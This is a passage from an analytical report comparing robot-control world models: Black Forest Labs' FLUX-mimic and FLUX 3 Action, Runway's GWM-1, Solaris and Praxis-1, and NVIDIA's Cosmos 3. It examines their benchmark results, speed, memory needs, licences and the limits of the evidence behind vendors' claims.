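A larger qualification is that the data budgets include only the recordings used to train the policy, which pair video with the robot's movements. They exclude the backbone's pretraining, which included video of all four benchmark tasks. The backbone had therefore already learned to predict what the foam-cover task looks like before FLUX-mimic received its first hour of demonstrations. It may even have trained on video from the demonstrations withheld in the one-hour test, without the movement data. By contrast, the published pretraining mix of π0.5 contains no industrial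 tasks.

The study demonstrates a saving in action-labelled data, which is still useful. An operator has to record such data by guiding a robot through the task, which ties up the robot, the parts and the fixtures. Ordinary video is easier to collect, for example from a worker who wears a camera during normal work. But a factory introducing a new job would also need some of that video and the computing to train the backbone on it, and the two-hour figure includes neither.

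It is still unclear how many demonstrations FLUX-mimic would need for a job absent from all its training, as MoveTheNeedle.news also points out. The researchers could find out by removing the foam-cover footage from the backbone's pretraining and repeating the six runs. If FLUX-mimic still reached about 77% after two hours, its advantage would come from general video, but if it fell to the level of the other policies, most of that advantage would come from the industrial footage.

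The test conditions were also easier than those in a factory. To make the results reproducible, the team used a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background, and varied the position and orientation of the parts in five or six set ways per task. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it leaves out the changing light, passing people and worn containers of a working plant. Such changes might most affect policies trained on an hour or two of demonstrations, because their training data includes so few examples.

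A manufacturer may benefit from collecting more than two hours of demonstrations. Suppose a robot fills 400 rows of foam covers a day. At the 77.5% success rate reached with two hours of demonstrations, someone has to deal with 90 failures a day. At the 95% reached with eight hours, that falls to 20, so the six extra hours would probably pay for themselves within days. The success rate was no higher at 32 hours than at eight. The version trained on all the tasks together completed 20 of 20 attempts, but a robot with a 95% success rate would have about a 36% chance of doing the same.

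## FLUX 3 Action: an open-weight model for robot control

Black Forest Labs (BFL) published the weights and code of FLUX 3 Action on 22 September 2026, and within ten weeks researchers at Apple, Northeastern University and General Motors had run their own tests. This makes the model easier to check than FLUX-mimic, which BFL and mimic supply only to industrial partners they select. Nearly everything known about FLUX-mimic comes from the companies that build or buy it.

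FLUX 3 Action's open weights come under a non-commercial licence called FLUX Kommunity, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article on the news site MarkTechPost. A university can download the model and adapt it to its own robot, but a factory needs a separate agreement with BFL to use it in production.

FLUX 3 Action is a world action model (WAM) with 7 billion parameters. Like FLUX-mimic, it derives from the FLUX 3 backbone. It generates the future frames and the robot's movements together, whereas FLUX-mimic uses a separate action expert to generate the movements and does not fully generate the video.

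### From three cameras to two seconds of movement

BFL released a version for DROID, a common research setup that consists of a Franka arm, a two-finger Robotiq gripper and three cameras. With the settings that Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) used in *Same Goal, Different Words*, a study of how robots respond to rewording, one cycle works like this:

1. The model receives one current picture from each camera (one on the robot's wrist and two beside the table), the robot's state and an instruction. A frozen language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, encodes the instruction but doesn't process the pictures.
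2. In place of the future frames and the next 32 movements, the model receives noise.
3. Over four denoising steps, it turns the noise into a short video and a matching action chunk.
4. The robot carries out all 32 movements at 15 per second, which takes 32 / 15 = 2.13 seconds. The cameras then supply new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Predicting video makes each cycle computationally intensive, and WAMs often use guidance, which adds a second pass through the network at each denoising step. BFL therefore offers two faster versions alongside the base model. The guidance-distilled version is trained to reproduce the guided output without the extra pass, and the single-step version does all the denoising in one step. Where the base model takes four steps, it needs roughly eight passes, compared with four for the guidance-distilled version and one for the single-step version.

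### From general video to one robot

BFL trained the model in three stages. It began with the general FLUX 3 pretraining on images, video and sound, then trained the model jointly on video and actions, and finally finetuned it for a particular robot.

According to Le Fil IA, the joint stage uses a mixture of the original pretraining data and video with matching action records. The action records come from video games, human hands, portable grippers and fourteen kinds of robot that people operated remotely. These sources have different controls. For example, a one-armed robot has fewer joints than a two-armed one. Most therefore use a shared format of 50 numbers, called EE50, so that one network can learn from all of them.

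BFL also tested how much the pretraining contributes. A network trained only on DROID demonstrations succeeded in less than 1% of trials on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark, compared with 11.6% for a network that also had the pretraining. That is a large improvement, but a network with no pretraining is a weak baseline. A comparison with a network pretrained on still images would better show what video adds. The finished model scores about 42%, so most of its ability appears only after the later steps, presumably mainly the joint training on video and actions.

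### RoboLab-120

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tabletop pick-and-place tasks for a DROID-style Franka arm in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. NVIDIA researchers developed it with colleagues at the universities of Toronto and Sydney. Each model normally attempts each task ten times, for a total of 1,200 attempts.

According to NVIDIA, the tasks test three abilities. Visual tasks, such as finding the small red cup, depend on colour, size or category. Procedural tasks involve stacking, turning or using objects, and relational tasks involve counting, relative position or instructions with several parts. Each task comes with three versions of its instruction, as shown on NVIDIA's *RoboLab* project page. For a banana and a bowl, the default is "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl", the vague version is "Put the fruit in the bowl", and the specific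 version adds that the banana is yellow and the bowl is red.

These were the main results at the release, all with the default instructions:

| Model | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, leaderboard entry | 7 billion | 42.92% |
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 7 billion | 42.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action, single-step | 7 billion | 38.3% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (NVIDIA's WAM) | 16 billion | 36.8% |
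| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence's VLA) | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |

The leaderboard lists 515 successes in 1,200 trials, or 42.92%. Black Forest Labs (BFL) reports 42.2% for the guidance-distilled version, with a standard error of 0.36 points. A single round of 1,200 trials would have a larger standard error, so BFL's figure is presumably an average over several rounds. The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. For the single-step version, BFL reports 38.3% in its text and 37.92% in its chart of the models running at reduced precision.

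FLUX 3 Action set a record in September, although it failed 685 of 1,200 attempts. Its lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is large enough to be convincing. The single-step version's lead of 1 to 1.5 points is too small to be convincing, because Cosmos 3 Nano's score could easily vary by that much between rounds.

NVIDIA's leaderboard also breaks the results down by type of task:

| Tasks | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos 3 Nano | π0.5 |
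|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 49.1% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Moderate | 39.2% | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Complex | 28.2% | 25.3% | 13.5% |
| Visual | 35.6% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Procedural | 35.9% | 27.3% | 21.8% |
| Relational | 49.5% | 49.3% | 33.8% |

FLUX 3 Action is much better than Cosmos 3 Nano at tasks that depend on recognising objects or handling them in particular ways. On relational tasks the two are nearly level, with 208 and 207 successes in 420 trials. On complex tasks, FLUX 3 Action leads by five successes in 170 trials.

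By 5 December, FLUX 3 Action had lost the record and shared sixth place with a system called Cosmic. Three entries had passed 50%, and Praxis-1, a larger WAM from Runway, had reached 46.2%. NVIDIA had paused new submissions while it revised the process.

AMP1 came first with 86.0%. It is a harness, software that lets a general AI model, rather than a specialised robot model, see camera images, run code and control the arm directly. The general model had no robot demonstrations or training for the benchmark. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple present AMP1 in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026).

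The Apple team also examined AMP1's failures and found that many were caused by flaws in the benchmark. In 25 of the 120 tasks, either the object is too heavy or awkwardly shaped for the gripper, or the automatic check can reject a correct result. But these flaws can't explain most of FLUX 3 Action's failures. Even if all 515 of its successes came from the other 95 tasks, it would have succeeded in only 515 of 950 trials, or 54%.

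### Two ways to measure speed

BFL measures speed mainly by the real-time factor, the seconds of computing needed per second of robot motion. Multiplying it by the length of motion a model predicts at once gives the computing time per call. The table uses BFL's measurements on a B200, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The 2.13-second length of motion for Cosmos 3 Nano comes from Abbas and colleagues, who ran it with the same 32 movements at 15 per second.

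| Model | Real-time factor | Motion per call | Computing time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 0.048 | 2.13 s | 0.10 s |
| FLUX 3 Action, single-step | 0.015 | 2.13 s | 0.03 s |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.150 | 2.13 s | 0.32 s |
| π0.5 | 0.032 | 1.0 s | 0.03 s |

FLUX 3 Action is faster than Cosmos 3 Nano by both real-time factor and time per call. The single-step version takes the same time per call as π0.5, but it is about twice as fast by real-time factor, only because it predicts a longer stretch of motion in each call. The guidance-distilled version is slower than π0.5, taking 1.5 times as long per second of motion and about three times as long per call.

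The real-time factor is the right measure for a robot that carries out each chunk in full, because it reflects how much computing the robot needs to keep moving. But the robot uses no new images during each 2.13-second chunk, so its worst-case response time with the guidance-distilled version is about 2.2 seconds, compared with about one second for π0.5.

Developers can shorten that delay by using only the start of each chunk. If the robot carries out 8 of the 32 movements, or 0.53 seconds' worth, before getting a new plan, the guidance-distilled version needs 0.10 / 0.53 = 0.19 seconds of computing per second of motion, four times BFL's figure. The single-step version needs 0.06 seconds, the same as π0.5 would need at that interval, so it has a speed advantage only when the robot follows the longer plan.

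BFL states that its advantage over π0.5 is in real-time factor rather than latency per call. Across the workstation and data-centre chips BFL tested, the single-step version's real-time factor was 1.34 to 2.28 times better than π0.5's. However, BFL ran its own model and Cosmos 3 Nano at FP8 precision, which stores each number in one byte, but timed π0.5 only at BF16, which uses two.

Small laboratories also have to consider memory. FLUX 3 Action needs 32 GB at BF16 or 24 GB at FP8, according to Le Fil IA, but its entry on NVIDIA's leaderboard lists 69 GiB. For π0.5, the leaderboard gives only a minimum of 8 GB.

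### Results on real arms

Positronic Robotics, a company that benchmarks robot models, compared the three on a real arm. Le Fil IA reports that FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. The test was blind. Positronic describes its usual procedure in *introducing phail*, which covers a benchmark it launched earlier in the year. Software rotates the models at random, and the operator who starts and scores each run doesn't know which one is controlling the arm. Otherwise, an operator who expects one model to win may place the objects more helpfully or score a doubtful grasp more generously.

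The result shows a clear difference between π0.5 and both WAMs, but not between the two WAMs. If FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos 3 Nano both had a true success rate of about 92%, FLUX 3 Action would still finish ahead in about 40% of such tests. Reliably detecting a difference between 93% and 90% would take more than 1,000 trials per model. The test does support BFL's claim of efficiency, since FLUX 3 Action did about as well as a model with more than twice as many parameters.

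Bagherieh and colleagues tested FLUX 3 Action, π0.5 and AMP1 on harder tasks, using a real Franka arm with a DROID-like camera setup. They gave each system nine attempts at twelve tasks. AMP1 used Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model from Anthropic. The table shows some of the tasks and the overall total.

| Task | FLUX 3 Action | π0.5 | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube and the banana in the bowl | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
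| Put the Rubik's cube to the left of the bowl | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Pack canned foods into the bin | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Pour the blue cubes onto the plate | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the bin | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Put all the lemons and the orange on the plate | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
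| **All twelve tasks** | **49 of 108** | **30 of 108** | **104 of 108** |

FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 93% of trials for Positronic and 45% for Apple, most likely because the tasks were different. It reliably puts a named object in an obvious place. It often fails when the instruction contains an exception, when there are several similar objects to find, or when the robot has to use a tool.

Apple was testing its own system, AMP1, and one rule favoured it. If a collision stopped the arm, AMP1 could clear the error and continue, whereas the trial ended for the other two. That could explain some of the 55-success gap, but hardly all of it.

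AMP1 was much slower than FLUX 3 Action. It took 94 seconds on average to put the Rubik's cube beside the bowl, compared with 20, and 182 seconds to move the cube and the banana, compared with 30. In its successful trials across all the tasks, AMP1 spent three quarters of the time waiting for Claude to reason.

### Changing the words

FLUX 3 Action is sensitive to how people phrase an instruction. When Bagherieh and colleagues ran the released model on RoboLab-120 with the vague instructions, its success rate fell from 42.9% to 28.4%. π0.5 dropped from 28.0% to 15.2%, while AMP1 lost less than two percentage points with its best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

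Abbas and colleagues tested a subtler change in wording. In one simulated scene, the robot had to move a mustard bottle to the right of a box of raisins. Two instructions both told it to move the bottle, but one described the goal as "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" and the other as "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle". From the same eight starting arrangements, FLUX 3 Action reached the goal in all eight runs with the first wording and in two of eight with the second.

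The researchers then tested the model's text encoder alone on ten such goals. It interpreted all ten correctly when the wording began with the object to move, but only four when it began with the other object. In all six errors it reversed the relation, for example by mistaking right for left. This suggests the weakness is in the component that processes the instruction, rather than in what FLUX 3 learned about objects from video. But a correct interpretation didn't guarantee success, since FLUX 3 Action never put a box of butter to the left of the raisins under any wording.

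FLUX 3 Action also often disturbed objects after placing them correctly. Abbas and colleagues let every run continue after the goal was reached. Not counting goals that were already met at the start, the model achieved a stable placement in 76 of 216 runs, but only 34 of those placements still met the conditions in the final second. A robot that puts the bottle in the right place and then picks it up again needs another program to stop it once the goal is reached.

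Simulated results can also differ sharply from real ones. Given the instruction "Put the rubiks cube to the left of the bowl", FLUX 3 Action succeeded in all nine runs on Apple's arm but in only one of eight in the simulated scene. The two tests used different scenes and scoring. Abbas and colleagues required the cube to stay almost still, within a set angle of the bowl and clear of the gripper, for one second. Even so, a gap this wide is a reason not to treat either figure as a measure of the model's general ability to place a cube.

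FLUX 3 Action predicts video along with movements, so an operator might be able to stop the robot if the predicted frames show it reaching for the wrong object. Abbas and colleagues tried to test this using one prediction from each of their 864 runs, which covered FLUX 3 Action and two Cosmos 3 models. They had two vision-language models describe the predicted video, then checked whether the descriptions helped to forecast mistakes. The descriptions didn't help, but the two vision-language models agreed on the final arrangement in only 20% of the videos, so it's unclear whether the predictions lack useful information or the vision-language models failed to extract it.

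### Pairing it with a reasoning model

FLUX 3 Action is fast but follows complicated instructions badly. BFL therefore leaves the planning to a general reasoning model, which is slower, and uses FLUX 3 Action for the movements. BFL reports up to 53.64% more success per dollar from this combination.

Le Fil IA gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with and without FLUX 3 Action. At maximum reasoning effort without FLUX 3 Action, Astra completed every episode, at $13.47 and more than 16 minutes per success. At low effort with FLUX 3 Action, it completed 90% of episodes, at $8.77 and 8 minutes per success. The second setup therefore achieved 13.47 / 8.77 = 1.54 times as many successes per dollar.

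Those set-ups differed in both reasoning effort and the use of FLUX 3 Action. Lower effort would save money even if Astra moved the arm itself, so fast control can't account for all of the 54%. Comparing the pair with Astra alone at low effort would isolate the benefit of fast control.

Whether the saving is worthwhile also depends on the cost of a failure. Over 100 episodes, the pair would cost about $789 and fail ten times, while Astra alone would cost $1,347 and never fail. The pair is cheaper unless each failure costs more than about $56 to fix. A damaged car part might cost that much, but a dropped banana would not. Both options are expensive for routine work. At eight minutes and $8.77 per success, the pair costs about $66 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the robot.

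Apple's researchers and BFL disagree about how best to proceed. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that AMP1 isn't practical yet, but argue that neither is a fast policy that fails every other task. They expect general models to become cheaper and faster, and would rather speed up a capable system than make a fast one more capable. BFL argues that latency and size still limit reasoning models, so robots need a small, fast model to handle movement.

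Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026), an analysis of several robot benchmarks, ranks general-purpose large language models first and second for ability, ahead of every system designed for robot control. It also finds that robots remain slow and that the most capable systems cost the most. FLUX 3 Action could therefore still be useful as the component that moves the arm, even if it no longer competes as a complete robot controller. That role would shrink if general-purpose models became fast enough to control the arm themselves.

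BFL is also trying action prediction in video games, where speed matters too because a character may hit a wall before a slow model predicts the turn. It uses games to test navigation and sees software agents that operate computers as a later application. Games are also convenient for training because they can record every button press alongside the picture.

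## Runway: from video clips to interactive worlds and robots

Runway has taken much the same route as Black Forest Labs (BFL), from creative tools to models for robots, but it has put more work into simulation. Runway's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, advertises models that can "understand, simulate and act in the world". BFL uses nearly the same words, with "predict" in place of "simulate". Runway also has interactive world models, which generate video continuously and respond to a user's or robot's inputs as they run. BFL had released no such models by early December 2026.

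Runway set itself this goal three years earlier. In the December 2023 post, co-founder Anastasis Germanidis called Gen-2 an early and limited world model. He wrote that Runway still wanted models that could keep a consistent map of an environment, let people move around and interact in it, and imitate how its inhabitants behave. Gen-2 made only short clips and struggled with complicated object or camera movements.

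### From whole clips to single frames

An ordinary video generator produces a clip all at once. For a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second, the network refines all 240 frames together at every denoising step, so it can use late frames to work out early ones. If the clip ends with a cup in pieces on the floor, the hand in the opening frames may already be moving too fast. This suits film-making, where a user may want to specify the last frame as well as the first.

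It also rules out live control. The first frame isn't finished until the last one is, so a user can't step in before the cup falls. A user who wants a gentler push three seconds in has to write a new request and wait for a new clip. Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) puts that wait at seconds or minutes, whereas software stops feeling interactive at a delay of about half a second.

GWM-1, announced on 11 December 2025, generates one frame at a time. Runway started from its video generator Gen-4.5 and made it autoregressive, meaning that it produces each frame from the ones before it. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) lists camera positions, robot commands and audio as possible inputs. For a simulated push, the cycle would run like this:

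1. The user supplies a starting picture of a cup and a robot's gripper.
2. The robot's software sends a command, such as a movement of two centimetres to the left.
3. The network receives the frames so far, the command, and noise in place of the next frame. It removes the noise, which produces the frame that should follow from the command.
4. The software shows the frame, adds it to the history and takes the next command.

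Here GWM-1 takes the action as an input, so it is a world model in the strict sense. Runway advertises it as a way to explore alternative outcomes without using a physical robot.

But errors build up, because each new frame depends on frames the network made itself. Suppose the cup should stand still, but every frame puts it a tenth of a pixel too far to the right. Two minutes of video at 24 frames per second is 2,880 frames, so the cup would end up 288 pixels from where it started, more than a fifth of the width of a 720p picture. Small errors do the most damage when they always go the same way. If they went left and right at random, they would mostly cancel, and the cup would typically drift only about five pixels.

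Errors can also grow from frame to frame. A network trained on real video may predict badly when earlier frames contain a smeared or misshapen cup, making the next frame even worse. A generator that makes a whole clip at once can adjust early and late frames to fit each other, but a live model can't change a frame the user has already seen.

Robot policies such as NVIDIA's DreamZero limit this problem by replacing predicted frames with real camera frames, which a simulator doesn't have. At launch, GWM-1 could run for up to two minutes.

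### Three models under one name

GWM-1 is a family of three models. GWM Worlds generates places that people can move through, GWM Avatars generates characters that talk and listen, and GWM Robotics predicts video from a robot's movements. Runway trained each one separately, starting from Gen-4.5, and said it was working towards a single model for many subjects and kinds of action. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Runway didn't specify what data it used for GWM Robotics.

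Because these models are separate, a demonstration of one is limited evidence about another. According to Runway, someone using GWM Worlds can turn away from a building, turn back and find it still there. That requires good memory for places but involves no pushing or gripping, so it isn't evidence that GWM Robotics would slide a cup the right distance.

Germanidis, now co-chief executive, described the models as interactive versions of the company's video models in an interview with the French business site JDN, *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway) : "Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique"* (2026). Both use the same technology, and storytelling is still the core of the business. He conceded that working on so many things at once is "undeniably" a risk, so Runway is concentrating on robotics and video games, the two fields for which it has specialised models, and leaving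 the life sciences for later.

### Worlds and interfaces made while people use them

GWM Worlds 2, a research preview from 3 September 2026, generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second. To sustain that rate, it has to produce a frame every 42 milliseconds on average.

Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes two stages of training. Runway first taught its video-and-sound generator a format called WorldPrompt. The format has a lasting part, made up of an opening picture and a description of the scene, its characters and its "laws", such as gravity, and a changing part, which lists events with start and end times. In one example, a street sweeper gives a woman directions while sweeping leaves, and each line of speech and each movement is its own entry. This model followed the format but was too slow and still generated whole clips. In the second stage, Runway turned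 it into a live model that generates moment by moment.

Users steer the live version by typing actions and moving the camera. An action can apply to a character, such as swinging a sword, or to the scene, such as a rising flood. Users can also assign actions they use often to keys.

The camera input specifies exactly how the viewpoint moves and rotates in every frame, while typed actions leave details such as the force of a push unspecified. As a world model, GWM Worlds 2 is therefore much stricter about what a moving camera would record than about what a hand would do.

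Sessions have no preset length, an improvement on GWM-1's two minutes, but the scene can still drift away from the opening description as errors accumulate.

Solaris, which Runway had introduced three days earlier, applies the same approach to software. It builds on Gen-4.5 and generates the image of an app or website frame by frame, with no conventional interface code underneath. Someone in a virtual clothes shop could drag a shirt from a rack onto a photo of themselves, and Solaris would generate the result. It uses the user's input to generate the next frame, much as it uses text or pictures.

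Runway acknowledges that text, layout and the identity of objects have to stay the same throughout a session, and that generated video has historically been bad at keeping them consistent. Errors also matter more than in a film. Few viewers would notice a cup moving by five pixels, but a shopper would care if a price changed from $19 to $79. Generating every frame also costs more than sending someone a finished web page, although Runway says Solaris is orders of magnitude cheaper to run than a standard video model.

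In one of Runway's demonstrations, the same drag of the mouse on the same X-ray of a hand produces two entirely different responses. Runway presents this as flexibility, and for a designer it may be. But a robot developer needs the same drag to produce the same response every time, because a real cup responds to a given push in only one way. GWM Worlds 2 lets users write the laws of a scene, and Solaris is likewise meant to generate whatever world the user wants, whether or not its physics is realistic.

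Runway also proposes using Solaris to train software agents that use computers. An agent that practises on one hotel website may learn its layout and then fail on another, whereas generated websites could vary endlessly. A generated page that occasionally behaves oddly might do little harm during training.

### Testing a robot inside a video

Robot developers can use GWM-1 for a more demanding job: testing an action policy without a robot. The policy receives a generated picture and chooses a movement, and GWM-1 generates the frames that follow, which the policy then receives. After many rounds, the developer checks whether the policy completed its task, such as moving a cup to a tray. Runway says customers can test other developers' models this way, including OpenVLA.

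Such a test is reliable only if the simulated physics is accurate. If the gripper closes beside the cup and the generated cup still rises with it, a bad policy passes. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence, reporting that results inside its world model correlated at 0.95 with results on real robots. According to Runway, that compares well with more expensive methods that reconstruct the scene in 3D.

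A correlation this high means that policies that do better in the simulation nearly always do better in reality, but the success rates themselves may not match. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on a real robot, but 60%, 45% and 30% of the time in the simulation. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, yet every simulated rate is a quarter lower than the real one. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best policy, but not to promise a customer a success rate.

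The announcement omits the number of policies and tasks behind the figure, and a high correlation across only a few policies could be due to chance. Even so, Runway compared predictions with results on real robots, whereas BFL's video ratings and robot success rates don't test predictions this way.

### Praxis-1 and the case for ordinary video

Praxis-1 is Runway's first world action model (WAM), so it produces movements instead of taking them as input. Runway announced it on 30 September 2026, eight days after BFL published FLUX 3 Action, and released the weights on 11 November.

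Its main selling point is the training data. Robot demonstrations are scarce, while people upload huge amounts of ordinary video every day. Runway argues that a model can learn from this video how objects behave and what a half-finished task looks like, and then needs only a little data from a particular robot.

In September, Runway supported this with one experiment. It trained models on different amounts of video, finetuned them to place objects, and measured how far the objects ended up from the target. According to *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, the average error fell from roughly 18 cm with 10 hours of video to 16 cm with 1,000. At 1,000 hours, the average error was 16.1 cm for models trained on web video and 16.0 cm for models trained on video of human-operated robots, a difference well within the margin of error.

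Runway concludes from this that web video is as good as robot video for pretraining. The result supports that conclusion for this task and up to 1,000 hours. If the conclusion holds more widely, it also matters to BFL, which added special footage of people and robots handling objects to FLUX 3's training.

In the same experiment, however, a hundred times as much video reduced the error by only about a ninth, to 16 cm. A robot that misses by that much would often put a tennis ball beside the box. If the trend continued, 100,000 hours of video would still leave an error of about 14 cm. Much of Praxis-1's ability must come from something this experiment lacked, such as a larger network, far more video or better robot data.

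The September post showed videos of robots handling transparent objects, cloth, clutter and rows of near-identical items. Runway says policies trained only on demonstrations fail in these cases. The videos show that a robot can succeed, but the post gave no success rates. Runway labels the clips from two of its partners as playing at double speed.

### How Praxis-1 works

Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes Praxis-1 as a mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer with 27 billion parameters. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network have several versions, and each token passes through only some of them. This makes the model faster than its size suggests, but all the weights usually have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 54 GB. Runway says the model runs on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card with 32 GB of memory. It presumably does so by compressing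 the weights or keeping some of them outside the card's memory.

Like FLUX 3 Action, Praxis-1 generates video of what happens next together with the robot's movements. Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026), a Polish news report, says each plan covers 1.6 seconds. The robot moves, checks its surroundings and plans again. If a cup slips early on and the robot carries out the whole plan, it won't react for more than a second and a half.

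To use Praxis-1 on a new robot, a developer trains it further on examples from that robot. The developer can adjust the whole network or use LoRA, which takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional ones. Three companies have each finetuned the same original weights for a different robot: Noble Machines for a legged humanoid, Standard Bots for a six-axis industrial arm, and Ultra for a two-armed packing robot in a warehouse.

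In the test at Noble Machines, the humanoid learned from just half an hour of examples to pick up wooden boards one at a time and put them in a container, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Robot Report. The robot succeeded in all 15 attempts. When given an untidy pile of boards it hadn't encountered before, it cleared the pile in 6 out of 10 attempts.

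The second result is more informative about real work, where boards rarely lie in order. But with ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. According to the summary, the figures also come from a single partner and don't include the time per board. Runway released them, so they aren't outside test results like Apple's for FLUX 3 Action.

After an hour of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic still failed more often than it succeeded at sorting foam covers. This doesn't show that Praxis-1 learns faster, because placing covers right side up in slots takes more precision than Praxis-1's task of dropping boards into a container.

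### Praxis-1 against FLUX 3 Action

Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action are close rivals. Both are open-weight WAMs from companies that began in media generation, and both have been tried on some of the same tasks.

| | Praxis-1 | FLUX 3 Action |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released | 11 November 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Parameters | 27 billion | 7 billion |
| Motion planned at once | 1.6 s | 2.13 s |
| RoboLab-120, simulated | 555 of 1,200 | 515 of 1,200 |
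| Simple tasks on a real Franka FR3 arm | 88 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | FLUX Kommunity, non-commercial |

Praxis-1 is ahead in both tests, but neither lead is conclusive. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, a gap of 40 successes or more on RoboLab-120 would occur about one time in ten. A gap at least as large as the one Spider's Web reports on the real arm would be about as likely. Since Praxis-1 leads in both tests, it is probably a little better at simple tasks.

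Praxis-1 is also almost four times as large as FLUX 3 Action. BFL promotes FLUX 3 Action for its speed and small size as well as its success rate. Runway's release post lists the hardware that can run Praxis-1 but gives no computing times. A laboratory with one small graphics card might reasonably accept a few more failures to use a model that fits on it.

How well a company's video clips rank is evidently a poor guide to how well its robots will work. BFL's raters preferred FLUX 3's clips to those of Runway's Gen-4.5 in 77% of comparisons, yet Runway's robot model does at least as well as BFL's. The difference in model size complicates this comparison, and differences in the robot data may too.

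Runway accurately calls Praxis-1 the best WAM on NVIDIA's leaderboard, but the company's table includes only Praxis-1 and three models that it beats. As Le Fil Robotique notes, Praxis-1 was fifth overall, because the leaderboard also includes other kinds of system.

Runway's other simulated result has a weak baseline. After finetuning for Google's RT-1 robot, which was absent from its earlier training data, Praxis-1 succeeded 80.0% of the time in SimplerEnv, the simulator Chefer and colleagues used to test Self-Flow. Google's original RT-1 policy, introduced in 2022, scored 52.4%. The result shows that Praxis-1 can adapt to an unfamiliar robot, but comparing it with a recent model finetuned on the same data would better test whether video pretraining made the difference.

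### What robotics companies can buy

Before Praxis-1, Runway sold four robotics services, all based on GWM-1. Customers could rent a policy for their robot, license the video model to build their own policy, test policies in simulation, or have Runway's model generate extra training data, for example by adding new objects to existing recordings.

Runway's *Policy Model* describes how the first of these worked. Runway finetuned GWM-1 for the customer's robot and tasks and ran it in the cloud. The robot sent camera frames and its joint positions over the internet, and the model sent back movements for it to make. The customer didn't have to buy powerful computers, but the robot depended on a network connection, which many factories would be reluctant to accept.

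Praxis-1 removes that dependence. It can run on Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer that fits inside a robot. Its licence, unlike FLUX 3 Action's, lets companies use and modify it commercially without a separate agreement. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, argues that the licence matters more than the benchmark ranking, because hardware companies otherwise have to choose between renting a closed model and training a small one from scratch. He also doubts whether WAMs will work when unexpected physical contact makes the predicted video wrong.

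Runway also gives a political reason for the open licence. It wants American companies to lead in AI for physical machines and thinks they need open models to build on.

Runway is less positive about openness when it sells licences to its models. "Open weights hand you a weaker model and a to-do list", it tells companies on its licensing page. There it also offers robotics firms a licence to its world action model, with help from its staff. A firm with good engineers can download Praxis-1 for free, so Runway will probably have to earn its robotics income from that help and from services such as simulated testing.

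## NVIDIA Cosmos 3: a world model built for robots

Unlike Black Forest Labs (BFL) and Runway, NVIDIA already sold chips and simulators to robotics companies and carmakers, and it built Cosmos 3 for them. Cosmos 3 came out on 31 May 2026, according to NVIDIA's Cosmos fact sheet, *LLM Info*, less than eight weeks before FLUX 3. A single Cosmos 3 model can answer questions about a video, make a video with sound, predict what a robot's movement will do, and choose which movement the robot makes.

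### A reasoner and a generator

NVIDIA's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes two networks of the same design that run side by side and are connected at every layer. The reasoner takes in text, images and video, and writes text one token at a time, as a chatbot does. The generator makes images, video, sound and actions. NVIDIA trained it with flow matching, as BFL did with FLUX 3.

Information passes only from the reasoner to the generator. The word "gently" in "push the cup gently" can affect the generated frames, but those frames can't affect how the reasoner interprets the instruction. NVIDIA also kept the reasoner's weights fixed while pretraining the generator, so the reasoner gained nothing from what the generator learned about moving objects.

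The family has three sizes: Edge with 4 billion parameters, Nano with 16 billion and Super with 64 billion. Nano and Super build on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. To make the reasoner, NVIDIA trained Qwen3-VL further on 24 million examples, including robot, driving and warehouse scenes. It then copied the reasoner's weights as a starting point for the generator.

The reasoner's extra training helps the generator. NVIDIA trained two generators from scratch, one paired with its own reasoner and one with the original Qwen3-VL. On robot scenes, an automatic judge scored the generator with NVIDIA's reasoner 71.3 for accuracy and the other 66.5.

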